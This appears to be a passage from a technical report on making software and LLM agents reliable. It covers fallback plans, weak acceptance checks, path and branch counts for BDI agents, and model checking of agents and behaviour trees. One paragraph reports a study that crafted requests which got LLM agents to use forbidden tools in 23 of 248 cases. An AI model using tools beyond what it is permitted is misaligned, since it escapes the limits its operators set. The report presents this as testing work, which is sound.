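Even independent alternatives are of little use if the agent cannot tell which result is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option.

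The classic way to organise checks and alternatives in software is the recovery block. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a paper first published in 1975, aimed to let programs cope with mistakes left in their own design, and not only with broken hardware. A recovery block works as follows:

1. The program runs the first alternative and keeps the old value of anything it changes.
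2. An acceptance test examines the result. If the result passes, the program continues and ignores the other alternatives.
3. If the test fails, or the alternative crashes or takes too long, the program restores the old values and runs the next alternative.
4. If no alternative passes, the whole block fails, and the block that contains it tries its own next alternative.

This closely resembles how a BDI agent works through its plans, except that the program can undo a failed attempt. The acceptance test is usually only a partial check. In Melliar-Smith's example, a block sorts a list of numbers, and the test checks that the result is in order and has the same sum as the original list. This test takes little computation, but it would accept 2, 3 as the sorted version of 4, 1.

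Suppose each plan fails with probability P and the check misses a share m of the failures. The agent then moves on to the next plan only after a failure that the check catches, which has probability `D = (1 − m) × P`. With j plans:

- An honest failure, in which the agent runs out of plans and says so, has probability `D^j`.
- A silent failure, in which the agent accepts a bad result, has probability `m × P × (1 + D + D² + … + D^(j−1))`.

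The table assumes that the check misses 10% of failures, never rejects a good result, and makes its errors independently of the plans.

| Chance that each plan fails | Plans | Success | Honest failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6% | 1 | 81.4% | 16.7% | 1.9% |
| 18.6% | 3 | 97.3% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 90% | 3 | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| 90% | 10 | 46% | 12% | 42% |

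With three fairly reliable plans, the goal fails 2.7% of the time instead of 0.64%, and most of those failures are silent. Fallbacks turn many reported failures into successes, but they also turn some into silent failures. The second effect is large when the agent can barely do the task. After ten attempts at the 90% failure rate, almost half of the successes it reports are false.

Iyengar derives a similar formula for a check that can also reject good results. If an attempt is right and accepted with probability A, and wrong and accepted with probability B, the chance of a correct final result after j attempts is `A/(A+B) × (1 − (1 − A − B)^j)`. More attempts bring this chance closer to A/(A+B), but never above it. Rejecting a good result creates a further problem for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent starts a fallback after its first plan has already worked, so the refund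 agent might pay twice.

Silent failures can also build up from one level of the tree to the next. In Melliar-Smith's analysis, a plan can return a wrong result because of its own steps, with a small probability f, or because one of its k subgoals returned a wrong result that its check missed. If each check misses a fraction m of failures, the rate of silent failure at each level is about `m × (f + k × E)`, where E is the rate one level below. Errors from below shrink on the way up only if m × k is less than 1, so with three subgoals per plan, each check must miss less than a third of failures. If f is 1%, checks that miss 10% of failures keep the silent failure rate to 0.14% after four levels. If they miss 40%, the rate is 2.1% and still rising. In this approximation, giving a goal more than two plans doesn't change the rate.

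### Late successes and related checkers

A result that passes only after several failed attempts deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 10% chance that an attempt fails, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The check again misses 10% of failures. Of the results that pass on the first attempt, 9% are wrong, compared with 31% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 47% on the fourth. The share rises, even though the check misses the same proportion of failures each time, because the agent has finished most of the easy tasks by the later attempts and the remaining passes come mainly from hard ones.

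Measurements support this. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that the more attempts a problem needed before an answer passed an automatic check, the more often human experts found the passing answer wrong. LLM judges underestimated how often this happened. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined model-written programs checked by unit tests. Once the calculation included a penalty for accepting a faulty program, further attempts soon did more harm than good. An agent's owner can respond by setting a low limit on attempts or requiring a stricter check after each failure.

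Using an LLM as the checker often introduces another common cause of failure. Iyengar found that at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark. Adding judges can make accepted answers less reliable if majority voting increases the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of right ones.

Having the same judge reread the work helps only up to a point. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an LLM auditor caught 10.7% of 110 defective code changes in one reading and 30% in eight, but over the eight readings it also objected to 16% of the correct changes. This auditor came from a different company than the model whose work it read. When both came from the same company, going from one reading to eight raised the share of defective changes caught by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 19.3 when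 the companies differed.

These defects were harder to spot than a crash or an error message, but they show how little fallbacks help when the check is weak. If the check caught only 10.7% of failures, a goal with three plans that each fail 18.6% of the time would still fail 16.9% of the time, because the second and third plans would hardly ever start. Where possible, the check should therefore use evidence that does not come from a model's judgement, such as a payment service's record of whether the money for a refund has moved.

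## Counting the behaviours that fallbacks add, and limiting them

Fallbacks make an agent more reliable by giving it more ways to behave, all of which a tester has to check. A common measure of this work is the number of paths through the agent's program. A path is one possible sequence of choices, successes and failures, so testing every path takes at least one test per path. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the number of paths for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. They expected it to be large, but were surprised by how much fallbacks added to it.

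### The smallest tree

Suppose a goal has two plans, and each plan is a single action, a or b. The agent can try either plan first. Without fallbacks there are four paths, because the agent picks one action and that action succeeds or fails. With fallbacks there are six:

- a succeeds.
- b succeeds.
- a fails, then b succeeds.
- b fails, then a succeeds.
- a fails, then b fails.
- b fails, then a fails.

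The first four succeed and the last two fail. Each path that used to end in failure has become two longer ones, because the second plan can also succeed or fail.

### From one goal to a whole tree

For larger agents, Winikoff and Cranefield use the same regular tree as in their failure calculation, with j plans per goal and k subgoals per plan. Let S be the number of successful paths and F the number of failed ones. A lowest-level plan is a single action, so for it S and F are both 1. The other counts follow:

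- A goal fails only if all its plans fail. Each plan can fail in F(plan) ways, and the agent can try the plans in j! orders, so `F(goal) = j! × F(plan)^j`.
- A goal succeeds if i plans fail and the next one works, where i runs from 0 to j − 1. There are j!/(j − i − 1)! ways to choose and order these plans, so `S(goal) = Σ j!/(j−i−1)! × F(plan)^i × S(plan)`.
- A plan succeeds only if all its subgoals do, so `S(plan) = S(goal)^k`.
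- A plan can fail at any action or subgoal, after any successful way of getting that far, so `F(plan) = 1 + (F(goal) + S(goal)) × (1 + S(goal) + … + S(goal)^(k−1))`.

With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, a goal at the lowest level has the 4 successful and 2 failed paths listed above. A plan one level up has 4² = 16 successful paths and 1 + (2 + 4) × (1 + 4) = 31 failed ones. The goal above it has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful paths and 2 × 31² = 1,922 failed ones. One more level gives the last row of the table.

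| Depth | Successful, no fallbacks | Failed, no fallbacks | Successful, with fallbacks | Failed, with fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | 6.33 × 10^12 | 1.82 × 10^13 |

The tree at depth 3 is small, with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and a run without failures takes 13 actions. Running all its paths would still take almost 800 years at a thousand tests a second. The number of paths grows so fast because each way one plan can fail creates a separate path into the next plan, and the counts for successive subgoals multiply. In a depth-3 tree with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, fallbacks raise the number of successful paths from 1.6 million to about 10^107.

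About three quarters of the paths in the smaller tree end in failure, but if each action fails 5% of the time, only 3.2% of runs end that way. Random testing will therefore seldom reach these paths, even though they are the majority and are where the agent's recovery has gone wrong.

### How realistic the numbers are

The formulas describe an idealised agent, so Winikoff and Cranefield compared them with JACK, an established BDI platform. They programmed the smallest tree and a slightly deeper one in JACK, and forced every choice and every failure in turn. The first tree produced 6 traces and the second 162, exactly as the formulas predict.

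Winikoff and Cranefield also looked at a real application, a prototype for managing design changes at the carmaker Daimler, from the first request to the changed car. *BDI-Agents for Agile Goal-Oriented Business Processes* (Burmeister, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) describes the prototype, whose model had 60 goals to achieve, 85 plans and about 100 variables describing the situation. Winikoff and Cranefield counted 57 goals in the published diagram, which gives 294,912 successful paths without fallbacks. With fallbacks, there are about 10^12 if each plan has one action, 6 × 10^15 if it has two, and 3 × 10^20 if it has four.

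These figures may be too low, because some of the real plans contain branches. They may also be too high, because they rest on the assumption that every other plan for a goal is available after one fails. In an example from Burmeister and colleagues, three plans for finding the person responsible for a change cover three different situations, so if one fails, the other two may well not apply.

The Daimler team tested the model with ten scenarios and still found that testing effort grew noticeably with the model's size. One of the main difficulties was keeping the plans' conditions consistent. The same variable could appear in many conditions, so a plan that changed it could activate or skip goals in a distant part of the process. Path counts miss this problem because they include only the steps the agent takes, not the values of its variables.

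Another possible objection is that most of the counted paths contain an implausible number of failures. In the tree of depth 2, only 426 of the 2,946 paths have two or fewer failed actions. But in larger trees, limiting failures still leaves too many paths. In the tree with about 10^107 successful paths, about 10^48 remain when at most a tenth of the actions in a run may fail.

The agent with 62 actions has 25 trillion paths, while a conventional program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion. Few conventional programs come near the maximum for their size. Winikoff and Cranefield examined all 8,448 possible programs with seven statements and found an average of 4.4 paths and a maximum of 12.

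### Covering branches instead of paths

Testers of ordinary software rarely try to cover every path. A common minimum is to cover every branch, meaning that each outcome of each decision occurs in at least one test. For an agent, a branch might be "the agent selects the bus plan" or "catching the bus fails".

*How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) derives the number of tests needed to cover every branch. Suppose the goal from the smallest tree occurs twice in a row. The first goal fails in 2 paths and succeeds in 4, each of which can be followed by any of the second goal's six paths, so covering every path takes 2 + 4 × 6 = 26 tests. Covering every branch takes 8, because the tests in which the first goal succeeds also test the second. For ten such goals in a row, the same formulas give 1,747,626 paths, but 24 tests are enough to cover every branch.

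*BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) found that the saving is very large in a whole tree. Its results differ slightly from those of the year before, with 141 tests for the smallest of four trees instead of 78. The last column of the table shows the most tests that a conventional program of the same size could need if 1% of its statements handle exceptions, a share at the upper end of what studies of real programs report.

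| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, depth | Paths, with fallbacks | Tests to cover every branch | Conventional program, every branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 141 | 122 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.6 × 10^107 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 9.1 × 10^157 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 1.1 × 10^185 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

By this standard, testing a BDI agent is feasible, and not always harder than testing a conventional program. Winikoff also found that switching fallbacks off does not significantly reduce the number of tests. One reason is that without fallbacks the first failure ends the run, so each of the 62 actions in the smallest tree needs a separate test in which it fails. With fallbacks, one run can include several failures.

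This is strong evidence against using the path count alone to argue that fallbacks make agents untestable. If covering every branch is enough, fallbacks add very little work for a tester.

### Branch coverage of LLM agents

Developers of agents built on large language models (LLMs) often don't meet even this minimum. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the test suites of ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the tests covered 41% of the branches in the harness code whose behaviour depends on the model's output, ranging from 7% for RD-Agent to 83% for Kimi Code.

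Recovery code was tested less thoroughly than most other code. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points, of which 51 dealt with error recovery. The tests exercised every outcome of only 9 of these 51 (18%), compared with 38% of the decision points that handled tool calls. A tool call has a fixed format, which makes test inputs easy to write, whereas a test of recovery may first have to recreate the events that led to the error. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable tools for this, including fake models that replay scripted responses.

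A test can also run a branch without detecting a fault in it. When Xiong and colleagues planted artificial faults in the code, the existing tests detected only about a third of them. About a quarter of the faults went undetected even though the tests ran the code containing them.

When an agent runs on a real model, a tester cannot even be sure of reaching a chosen branch. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, drew graphs of ten multi-agent LLM systems, showing which tools each agent may use and which other agents it may hand tasks to. They then generated user requests meant to trigger each connection. Within a limited number of attempts, they observed 54 of the 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of the 48 permitted handovers.

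They also wrote requests designed to get agents to use forbidden tools, and succeeded for 23 of 248 forbidden combinations. A test suite that only tried permitted actions would have missed these violations. But Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that even complete coverage of such a graph shows only that the tests exercised each connection, not that the agent behaved correctly.

### When history matters

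Whether branches are enough depends on how much the agent's earlier actions affect a plan's behaviour. Winikoff and Cranefield chose paths because the failed plan's effects are still in place when a fallback starts.

The refund agent illustrates what branch coverage can miss. In one test, the bank declines the card refund and the agent refunds the customer by bank transfer. In another, the card refund times out and the agent hands the case to a person. These two tests cover both ways for the card refund to fail, as well as the transfer and the handover. But neither test has a timeout followed by a transfer, the sequence in which the agent may pay the customer twice.

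History matters less if a failed plan leaves behind nothing that could affect a later one, as when it only reads data or reliably undoes its changes. It also matters less if the next plan checks the current state before relying on it, as the refund agent should do with a status check.

Contracts can extend this to larger agents. If every subgoal has a contract that covers both success and failure, a tester can test each goal separately, replacing its subgoals with stand-ins that succeed or fail on command. The total number of tests is then the sum of the numbers for each goal, rather than their product. By this report's own calculation, when the goals in the tree with 25 trillion paths are tested separately, each of the five upper goals has 62 paths and each of the 16 lowest goals has 6, for a total of 406.

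The weakness of this method is that a contract may leave out something important. Winikoff and Cranefield warn that it is hard to test a subgoal in every situation where the agent may attempt it. For example, a stand-in that always fails cleanly would never expose the double payment. Stand-ins should therefore imitate each kind of failure, including a timeout that leaves the result unknown. For subgoals with lasting effects, such as payments and deletions, testers should also run the real sequences of failure and fallback from start to finish.

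### Limiting the number of paths

Developers can also design the agent to have fewer paths. The simplest way is to have it keep a record of the plans it has tried. With neither this record nor a limit on attempts, the number of paths is infinite. The record helps even when attempts are limited. For example, if the agent may make four attempts at the goal in the smallest tree and keeps no record, there are 46 paths instead of 6.

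A fixed plan library is just as important. If an LLM can add new subgoals during a run, there is no finite tree to count. Winikoff and Cranefield studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a plan can raise the goal it is meant to achieve. Their example has one goal and two plans. One plan is a single action, and the other is an action followed by the same goal again. With a limit of 62 actions per run, this program has about 3.8 × 10^13 successful paths. With the refund agent's limit of 30 actions, it would have 7.75 million, according to a calculation made for this report with the same method. Limiting the length of a run guarantees that the agent stops, but it does not make the agent's behaviour easy to test exhaustively.

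Offering fewer alternatives greatly reduces the number of successful paths, especially near the top of the tree. In the tree of depth 3, adding a third plan for only the top goal would raise that number from 6.3 × 10^12 to 5.7 × 10^19. It would also lower the chance of failure from 3.2% to 0.6%, so the developer would have to decide whether the added reliability is worth making the agent harder to test.

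### Trying plans in a fixed order

A developer can keep every fallback and remove most of the paths by fixing the order in which the agent tries its plans. With two plans per goal, the formulas become `S(goal) = S(plan) × (1 + F(plan))` and `F(goal) = F(plan)²`. A goal at the lowest level then has 2 successful paths and 1 failed path. A goal one level up has 44 successful and 100 failed paths, and the top-level goal has 12,549,152 successful and 42,003,361 failed paths.

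The next table compares several designs for the same tree. The path counts in the first two rows are Winikoff and Cranefield's, and all other figures are original calculations using their formulas. These calculations assume each action fails 5% of the time, failures are independent, and all plans are equally reliable and always applicable. Where a level has no fallbacks and the order is fixed, the agent always uses the same plan.

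| Design | Successful paths | Failed paths | Chance that the goal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallbacks, free choice of plan | 128 | 614 | 49% |
| Fallbacks at all levels, any order | 6.33 × 10^12 | 1.82 × 10^13 | 3.2% |
| Fallbacks at all levels, fixed order | 12,549,152 | 42,003,361 | 3.2% |
| Fallbacks at the upper two levels, fixed order | 7,884 | 47,524 | 5.2% |
| Fallbacks at the top goal only, fixed order | 14 | 169 | 24% |
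| Fallbacks at the lowest goals only, fixed order | 16 | 71 | 38% |

Under these assumptions, fixing the order divides the number of successful paths by about 500,000 without affecting reliability. The total of 55 million is below the 7 billion paths that a conventional program of this size can have. Also removing the lowest-level fallbacks leaves about 55,000 paths, few enough to run in a simulator, and raises the chance of failure by only two percentage points.

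The placement of the remaining fallbacks makes a big difference. If only the lowest goals have fallbacks, the agent still has a 38% chance of failure, because most actions in a run belong to higher plans and are unprotected. A fallback at the top goal covers every action beneath it, but it often starts late. By then, the agent may have carried out up to 12 actions whose effects are still in place, so this design needs particularly careful testing of what a failed plan leaves behind.

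A fixed order also makes it practical to test all the likely paths. In the tree with fallbacks at all levels, only 135 paths contain two or fewer failed actions, compared with 478,498 if the agent can use any order. At a 5% failure rate, about 94% of runs would follow one of those 135 paths. A tester could run all of them and then concentrate on the rarer paths that would do the most harm.

Retries can achieve the same reliability. If every goal had only one plan but the agent retried each failed action once, the goal would again fail 3.2% of the time, and there would be 16,383 paths. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first, but a broken ticket machine will usually still be broken a moment later.

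An agent with a fixed order cannot adapt as well to its situation. An ordinary fallback node in a behaviour tree has the same weakness, which is why it would miss the bicycle in the "go home" example. If an agent can go back to plans it has skipped, it can try them in different orders, and most of the saving is lost.

Conditions add paths even if the agent never goes back, because each plan can then be skipped as well as succeed or fail. This raises the number of successful paths in the fixed-order tree from 12.5 million to about 26 billion. A fixed order therefore works best for plans that nearly always apply, such as two payment routes, and is less suitable where the best plan depends on changing conditions.

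### Winikoff and Cranefield's recommendations

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing cannot provide assurance for a whole BDI system. One response they discuss is to keep goal-plan trees shallow and sparse, but this reduces the flexibility that leads developers to choose BDI agents. They also consider disabling fallbacks, but reject this because the agent would lose its ability to recover. Both options seem less drastic given the designs above, since a developer can restrict the order of plans, or remove fallbacks from one level, and keep most of the reliability.

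They also considered more sophisticated testing. A tester could use knowledge of the environment to work out which failures are likely, look for patterns among the paths, or have a program search for challenging test cases. They were not optimistic, because even a clever selection covers a tiny fraction of the paths. The later result on branches is more encouraging, at least for agents whose plans depend little on history.

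If none of this is enough, an owner can deploy the agent with caution. Winikoff and Cranefield compare this to how society treats pilots and surgeons. Training and examinations cannot guarantee that a person will act correctly in every situation, so there is a co-pilot or a second check where mistakes could be disastrous. The owner then relies on safeguards around the agent instead of advance assurance about it, and those safeguards must themselves be tested.

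Winikoff and Cranefield also suggest supplementing tests with formal methods such as model checking, which automatically searches all states of a model for a violation of a property. Model checking can handle many paths at once instead of running them one by one, and it can combine results for separate subgoals. In 2014 they considered it promising but still limited to quite small agent programs.

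## Proving properties before deployment

A model checker searches every state that a model of the agent can reach. If it finds a run that breaks the property it is checking, it returns that run as a counterexample. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every run of the model, including runs that testers might not think to try.

### A search through eight states

Suppose the refund agent has a single fallback. It tries a card refund and, unless the card service confirms it, makes a bank transfer. The rule to check is that the customer never receives more than one payment.

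A state records everything that affects what can happen next. In this model, that means the agent's next step and the number of payments that have actually gone through. Each payment call has four possible outcomes: the service confirms the payment, the service declines it, the call times out before any money moves, or the call times out after the money has moved. The agent cannot tell the two timeouts apart, but the model has to include both. Each outcome is a transition, which is a move from one state to the next.

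| State | Agent's next step | Payments made | Can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card refund | 0 | B, C, D |
| B | None; it reports "paid" | 1 | – |
| C | Bank transfer | 0 | B, E, F |
| D | Bank transfer | 1 | F, G, H |
| E | None; it reports failure | 0 | – |
| F | None; it reports failure | 1 | – |
| G | None; it reports "paid" | 2 | – |
| H | None; it reports failure | 2 | – |

The model checker starts at A, confirms that the rule holds there, and lists B, C and D for exploration. B leads to no further states. From C it reaches B again, which it skips, and two new states, E and F. From D it reaches G, where the customer has received two payments. It then traces its steps back to A and returns the counterexample, in which the card refund times out after the money has moved and the bank transfer succeeds.

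The developer can repair this by adding a status check before the transfer and a handover to a person if the check times out. The new model has nine states, and the customer is not paid twice in any of them. However, the bank transfer can still time out after the money has moved, which leads to state F, where the agent reports failure to a customer who has been paid. The search does not detect this fault because the rule does not cover reports.

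To check that an event eventually happens, the model checker looks for a counterexample in which the run enters a loop and the event never occurs, such as an agent repeating a status check forever.

### Why there are fewer states than paths

The first model above has 13 paths and 8 states, so merging saves little. It saves far more in the 62-action tree from the path calculation, which has about 25 trillion paths but only 367 states if failed actions have no lasting effects.

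Such an agent's possible next steps depend only on the action it is about to carry out and the plans it has already tried for the goals above that action, so these define its state. A lowest-level goal has four states, because each of its two actions can be the first choice or the fallback. A plan one level up has three actions of its own and two of these goals, which makes 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 states. The goal above has two such plans, each of which can be the first choice or the fallback, which makes 44. The same calculation gives 91 states for a top-level plan and 364 for the top goal, and a start state and two end states bring the total to 367. A model checker explores each state once, whereas a tester who wants to cover every path must rerun the last subgoal for every way of reaching it.

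The saving shrinks when failed actions have lasting effects, because the state must then record them. Every yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. The Daimler prototype had about 100 variables, which would have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, even if each variable had only two values. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main limit on model checking. Many of the combinations never occur, and symbolic model checkers describe a large set of states with one formula instead of listing each one, but the problem remains.

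### Searching the agent's own program

A hand-written model may differ from the program that will run. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this by searching the program itself. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes how AJPF runs a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program in an interpreter written in Java. The interpreter runs on a special version of Java's virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and take another branch. The properties checked can refer to the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Searching a real program is exhaustive, but typically much slower than searching a simplified model.

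Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can fully model the world outside the program, so they check the agent's decisions instead of their effects. The property "nothing bad ever happens" becomes, roughly, "the agent never chooses something it believes is bad".

One example is a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. Each time the robot uses its sensors, the model checker AJPF checks both possible results, a person or no person. AJPF proved that if the robot believes it may leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never sees anyone, it will eventually believe that it has visited all nine squares.

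Neither result shows that the robot will find the person. To prove that, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the sensors are right, the robot is where it believes it is, and the person does not move. A separate theorem prover then derived the conclusion. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could always be somewhere else when the robot arrives. With this method, anyone reading the result can see the assumptions, which would otherwise be hidden in the code of a simulated world.

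A second robot keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. The sensors may never report this, so AJPF cannot prove that the robot frees the person. AJPF did prove that if the robot believes it knows where the person is, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe that they are free. For an agent that retries until it succeeds, a proof can often show only that the agent keeps trying, and the success of those attempts has to be assumed.

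To speed up the search, *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, extends AJPF so that it can export its model of the program to the general-purpose model checkers SPIN and PRISM. This also makes it possible to check richer kinds of properties. AJPF remains in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes using it to check a robot's decisions offline, so the check doesn't slow the robot down.

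### Failure recovery in BDI agents

Many early translations of BDI languages into model checkers left out failure recovery, the feature that matters most here. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022) included it in *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs*. They also objected that tools like AJPF check an implementation, which may behave differently from what the language's definition requires. They therefore modelled the definition of CAN, a language in which an agent keeps its untried plans as backups.

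A bigraph is a diagram in which items sit inside one another and links connect them. Here the items represent an agent's beliefs, plans and intentions, and rewriting rules replace one part of the diagram with another. For example, when a plan fails, a rule replaces it with the choice among the remaining plans. Archibald and colleagues proved that every step of a CAN agent corresponds to a finite series of such rewrites. The tool BigraphER applies the rules to generate all reachable states, and PRISM checks properties of the result.

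One example is a drone that has to retrieve an object. It has three plans that use different flight paths, a fourth that returns it to base if a sensor breaks, and a fifth that parks it and sends its position if the engine breaks. The proof shows that the agent always completes the task, whatever malfunctions. But the last two plans also count as completing the task, so this means that the drone always has a suitable response, not that it always brings the object back.

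In a second example, a drone analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. The property that both tasks finish turned out to be false, because the tasks share the drone's storage. The drone runs out of space if it saves its photographs before sending off the dust data.

Modelling the language so closely also revealed that two published definitions of CAN differ on how an agent falls back after a failure. In one, the agent can update its beliefs before it chooses the next plan. In the other, it must choose and start the next plan in the same step, so it could miss that the rain has just stopped.

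These models assume little about how the world changes while the agent is running. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues added a model of the environment that can change at every cycle of the agent's reasoning. Their example is a drone that patrols until it detects an object and then returns to base, but must never return in harsh weather. The first design broke this rule because the drone could detect an object while still parking because of a storm and leave at once, or the weather could turn harsh just after a detection. The corrected design requires good weather before the patrol can count as complete, and makes the return flight a goal that the drone can interrupt and resume.

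| Model | States | Time to build the model | Property checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless patrol | 239 | 7 s | The drone keeps pursuing its patrol | Holds |
| Dust and photographs | 731 | 20 s | Both tasks finish | Fails |
| Retrieval with backup plans | 644 | 80 s | The task always ends in a completed plan | Holds |
| Patrol in changing weather, first design | 167 | 54 s | The drone never returns in harsh weather | Fails |
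| Patrol in changing weather, corrected | 282 | 129 s | The drone never returns in harsh weather | Holds |

Checking a property in the first three examples took less than a tenth of a second once the model was built. Building the model took nearly all of the time. The last two models hide some intermediate steps, so their state counts are not directly comparable with those of the first three. All five models are tiny, and the build times suggest that this method is better suited to studying a tricky design than to verifying a full application.

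Even with the corrected patrol, the mission may never end. There may never be an object to detect, or the weather may turn harsh every time the drone is about to leave. Both are legitimate counterexamples, since the model allows them. A developer can rule them out by assuming that the weather eventually stays good for long enough, but then has to defend that assumption.

Another option is to calculate how likely such runs are. *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) gives actions a probability of failing and uses PRISM to analyse the resulting model. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, by the same group, also looks for the plan choices that make success most likely. This kind of analysis could replace the simple failure formulas used earlier for a regular tree, although its results are only as accurate as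 the probabilities it is given.

### Behaviour trees, one tick at a time

Behaviour trees have been verified at much larger sizes. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a single text file describing the tree, what each leaf node reads, changes and returns, how the environment may change between ticks, and which properties should hold. The tool translates this file for an existing model checker, nuXmv. When a variable can take several values, nuXmv tries all of them. The tool can also generate Python code to run on a robot, so the tree that runs comes from the same file as the tree that was checked.

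Besides linear temporal logic, the tool accepts computation tree logic (CTL), which can state that an outcome remains possible. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drone that picks a direction at random at every tick. The drone isn't guaranteed to reach its target, because it could fly north and south forever, but from every state there is some way to reach it. For an agent with fallbacks, a CTL property of this kind means that recovery is always possible, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover.

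When BehaVerify translates a tree, it calculates the outcome of a whole tick and treats that as one transition, a method that Serbinowska and colleagues call fastforwarding. This loses no information, because each node runs at most once per tick, in an order that the tree fixes. The state only has to hold the variables and any choices made during the tick. In the more obvious translation, each visit to a node is a transition, so the state must record which node is active and what the others have returned, which makes the state grow with the tree.

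The table shows how long nuXmv took with each translation on the same trees, with a limit of five minutes.

| Nodes in the tree | CTL, one step per tick | CTL, one step per node | Linear logic, one step per tick | Linear logic, one step per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.01 s | 0.14 s | 0.13 s | 0.56 s |
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.6 s | 1.3 s | 35 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53 s | 4.3 s | Over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.2 s | Over 5 min | 154 s | Over 5 min |

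For a tree of 263 nodes, the model has about 770 reachable states if each step covers a whole tick, and about 74,000 if each step covers one node. The benchmark is a favourable case because its trees use only a counter and one yes-or-no variable. A tree with many variables would still run into state explosion. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that BehaVerify had a similar advantage over a different tool, MoVe4BT, handling trees of 20,000 nodes against 200.

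The speed led to the discovery of a design fault. Ingrand had verified a drone controller with his own tool, which translates behaviour trees into a formal language that can also run the robot. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt that tree as closely as BehaVerify allows and found that the drone doesn't always land when its battery is critical. Some nodes in the tree record which child was running and resume it at the next tick. If the drone is already responding to a low battery when the level becomes critical, the tree resumes that response and skips the battery checks that would make the drone land. Ingrand had not included this property in his original verification.

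The fault comes from the difference between ordinary and reactive nodes. In the "go home" example, an ordinary fallback node only made the agent miss its bicycle, but here the same kind of memory keeps a drone in the air. Rewriting the tree without such nodes also cut the number of reachable states from about 7.5 million to 95,000, and the time needed to prove a limit on the drone's height from 87 seconds to half a second.

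### Proof without a search

A developer can also prove a safety property without visiting any states, by using an invariant. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every step keeps true, so it is always true, however many states there are.

The repaired refund agent shows how this works and why it takes skill. The desired statement is that at most one payment has gone through. It holds at the start, but a step could break it. If the agent were about to make a bank transfer when one payment had already gone through, the statement would be true before the transfer and false after it. The status check prevents this, but the statement does not include that fact. The developer has to strengthen it to "at most one payment has gone through, and if the next step is a payment, none has." Every step keeps this stronger statement true. A payment call can raise the number of completed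 payments from zero to one, but a status check then allows another payment only if the number is still zero. The same proof works for any number of payment routes.

Tadiello and Troubitsyna (2022), in *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B*, apply this method to behaviour trees. Event-B is a formal language in which a developer starts from an abstract model and adds detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new details are consistent with the earlier model. They use four stages: single nodes, a tree of nodes, the rules for ticking a behaviour tree, and one specific tree. They have already proved the first three, so a developer only has to supply the leaf nodes and safety invariants of a particular tree, such as keeping a robot at least five metres from obstacles.

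This approach handles variables with very many values better than BehaVerify does. But when a proof attempt fails, the developer may not know whether the property is false or the invariant is too weak, whereas a model checker returns a run that shows the fault. Invariants also cannot show that something eventually happens. Tadiello and Troubitsyna leave out parallel nodes and decorators, which wrap a single child, so their model does not cover the usual way of writing a retry.

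### Trees that watch themselves

If a developer cannot prove that a behavior tree avoids some situation, the tree can at least detect it and respond. In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) add monitors to the tree for this purpose. The developer writes a property in temporal logic, states where in the tree to check it, and adds a branch that responds when the monitor reports a violation. The tool turns the property into a small automaton, a machine that updates its state with each new observation, then generates both the monitor's code and a model of the monitor for nuXmv.

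The model allows the tree and its monitor to be verified together. This matters because a correct alarm is useless if the tree ignores it or responds too late. The model checker can therefore test a second property, for example that the drone always lands with power to spare. This property is false for the tree alone but should be true for the tree with its monitor and response. A successful check proves in advance that the fallback triggered by a warning works, whereas ordinary monitoring includes no such proof.

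### When combined trees stay safe and robust

These methods all check a finished tree. In their textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2018), Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren examine when the properties of subtrees carry over to the tree that combines them. Their results apply to robots whose next state depends only on the current state, and to trees that restart from the leftmost child at each tick.

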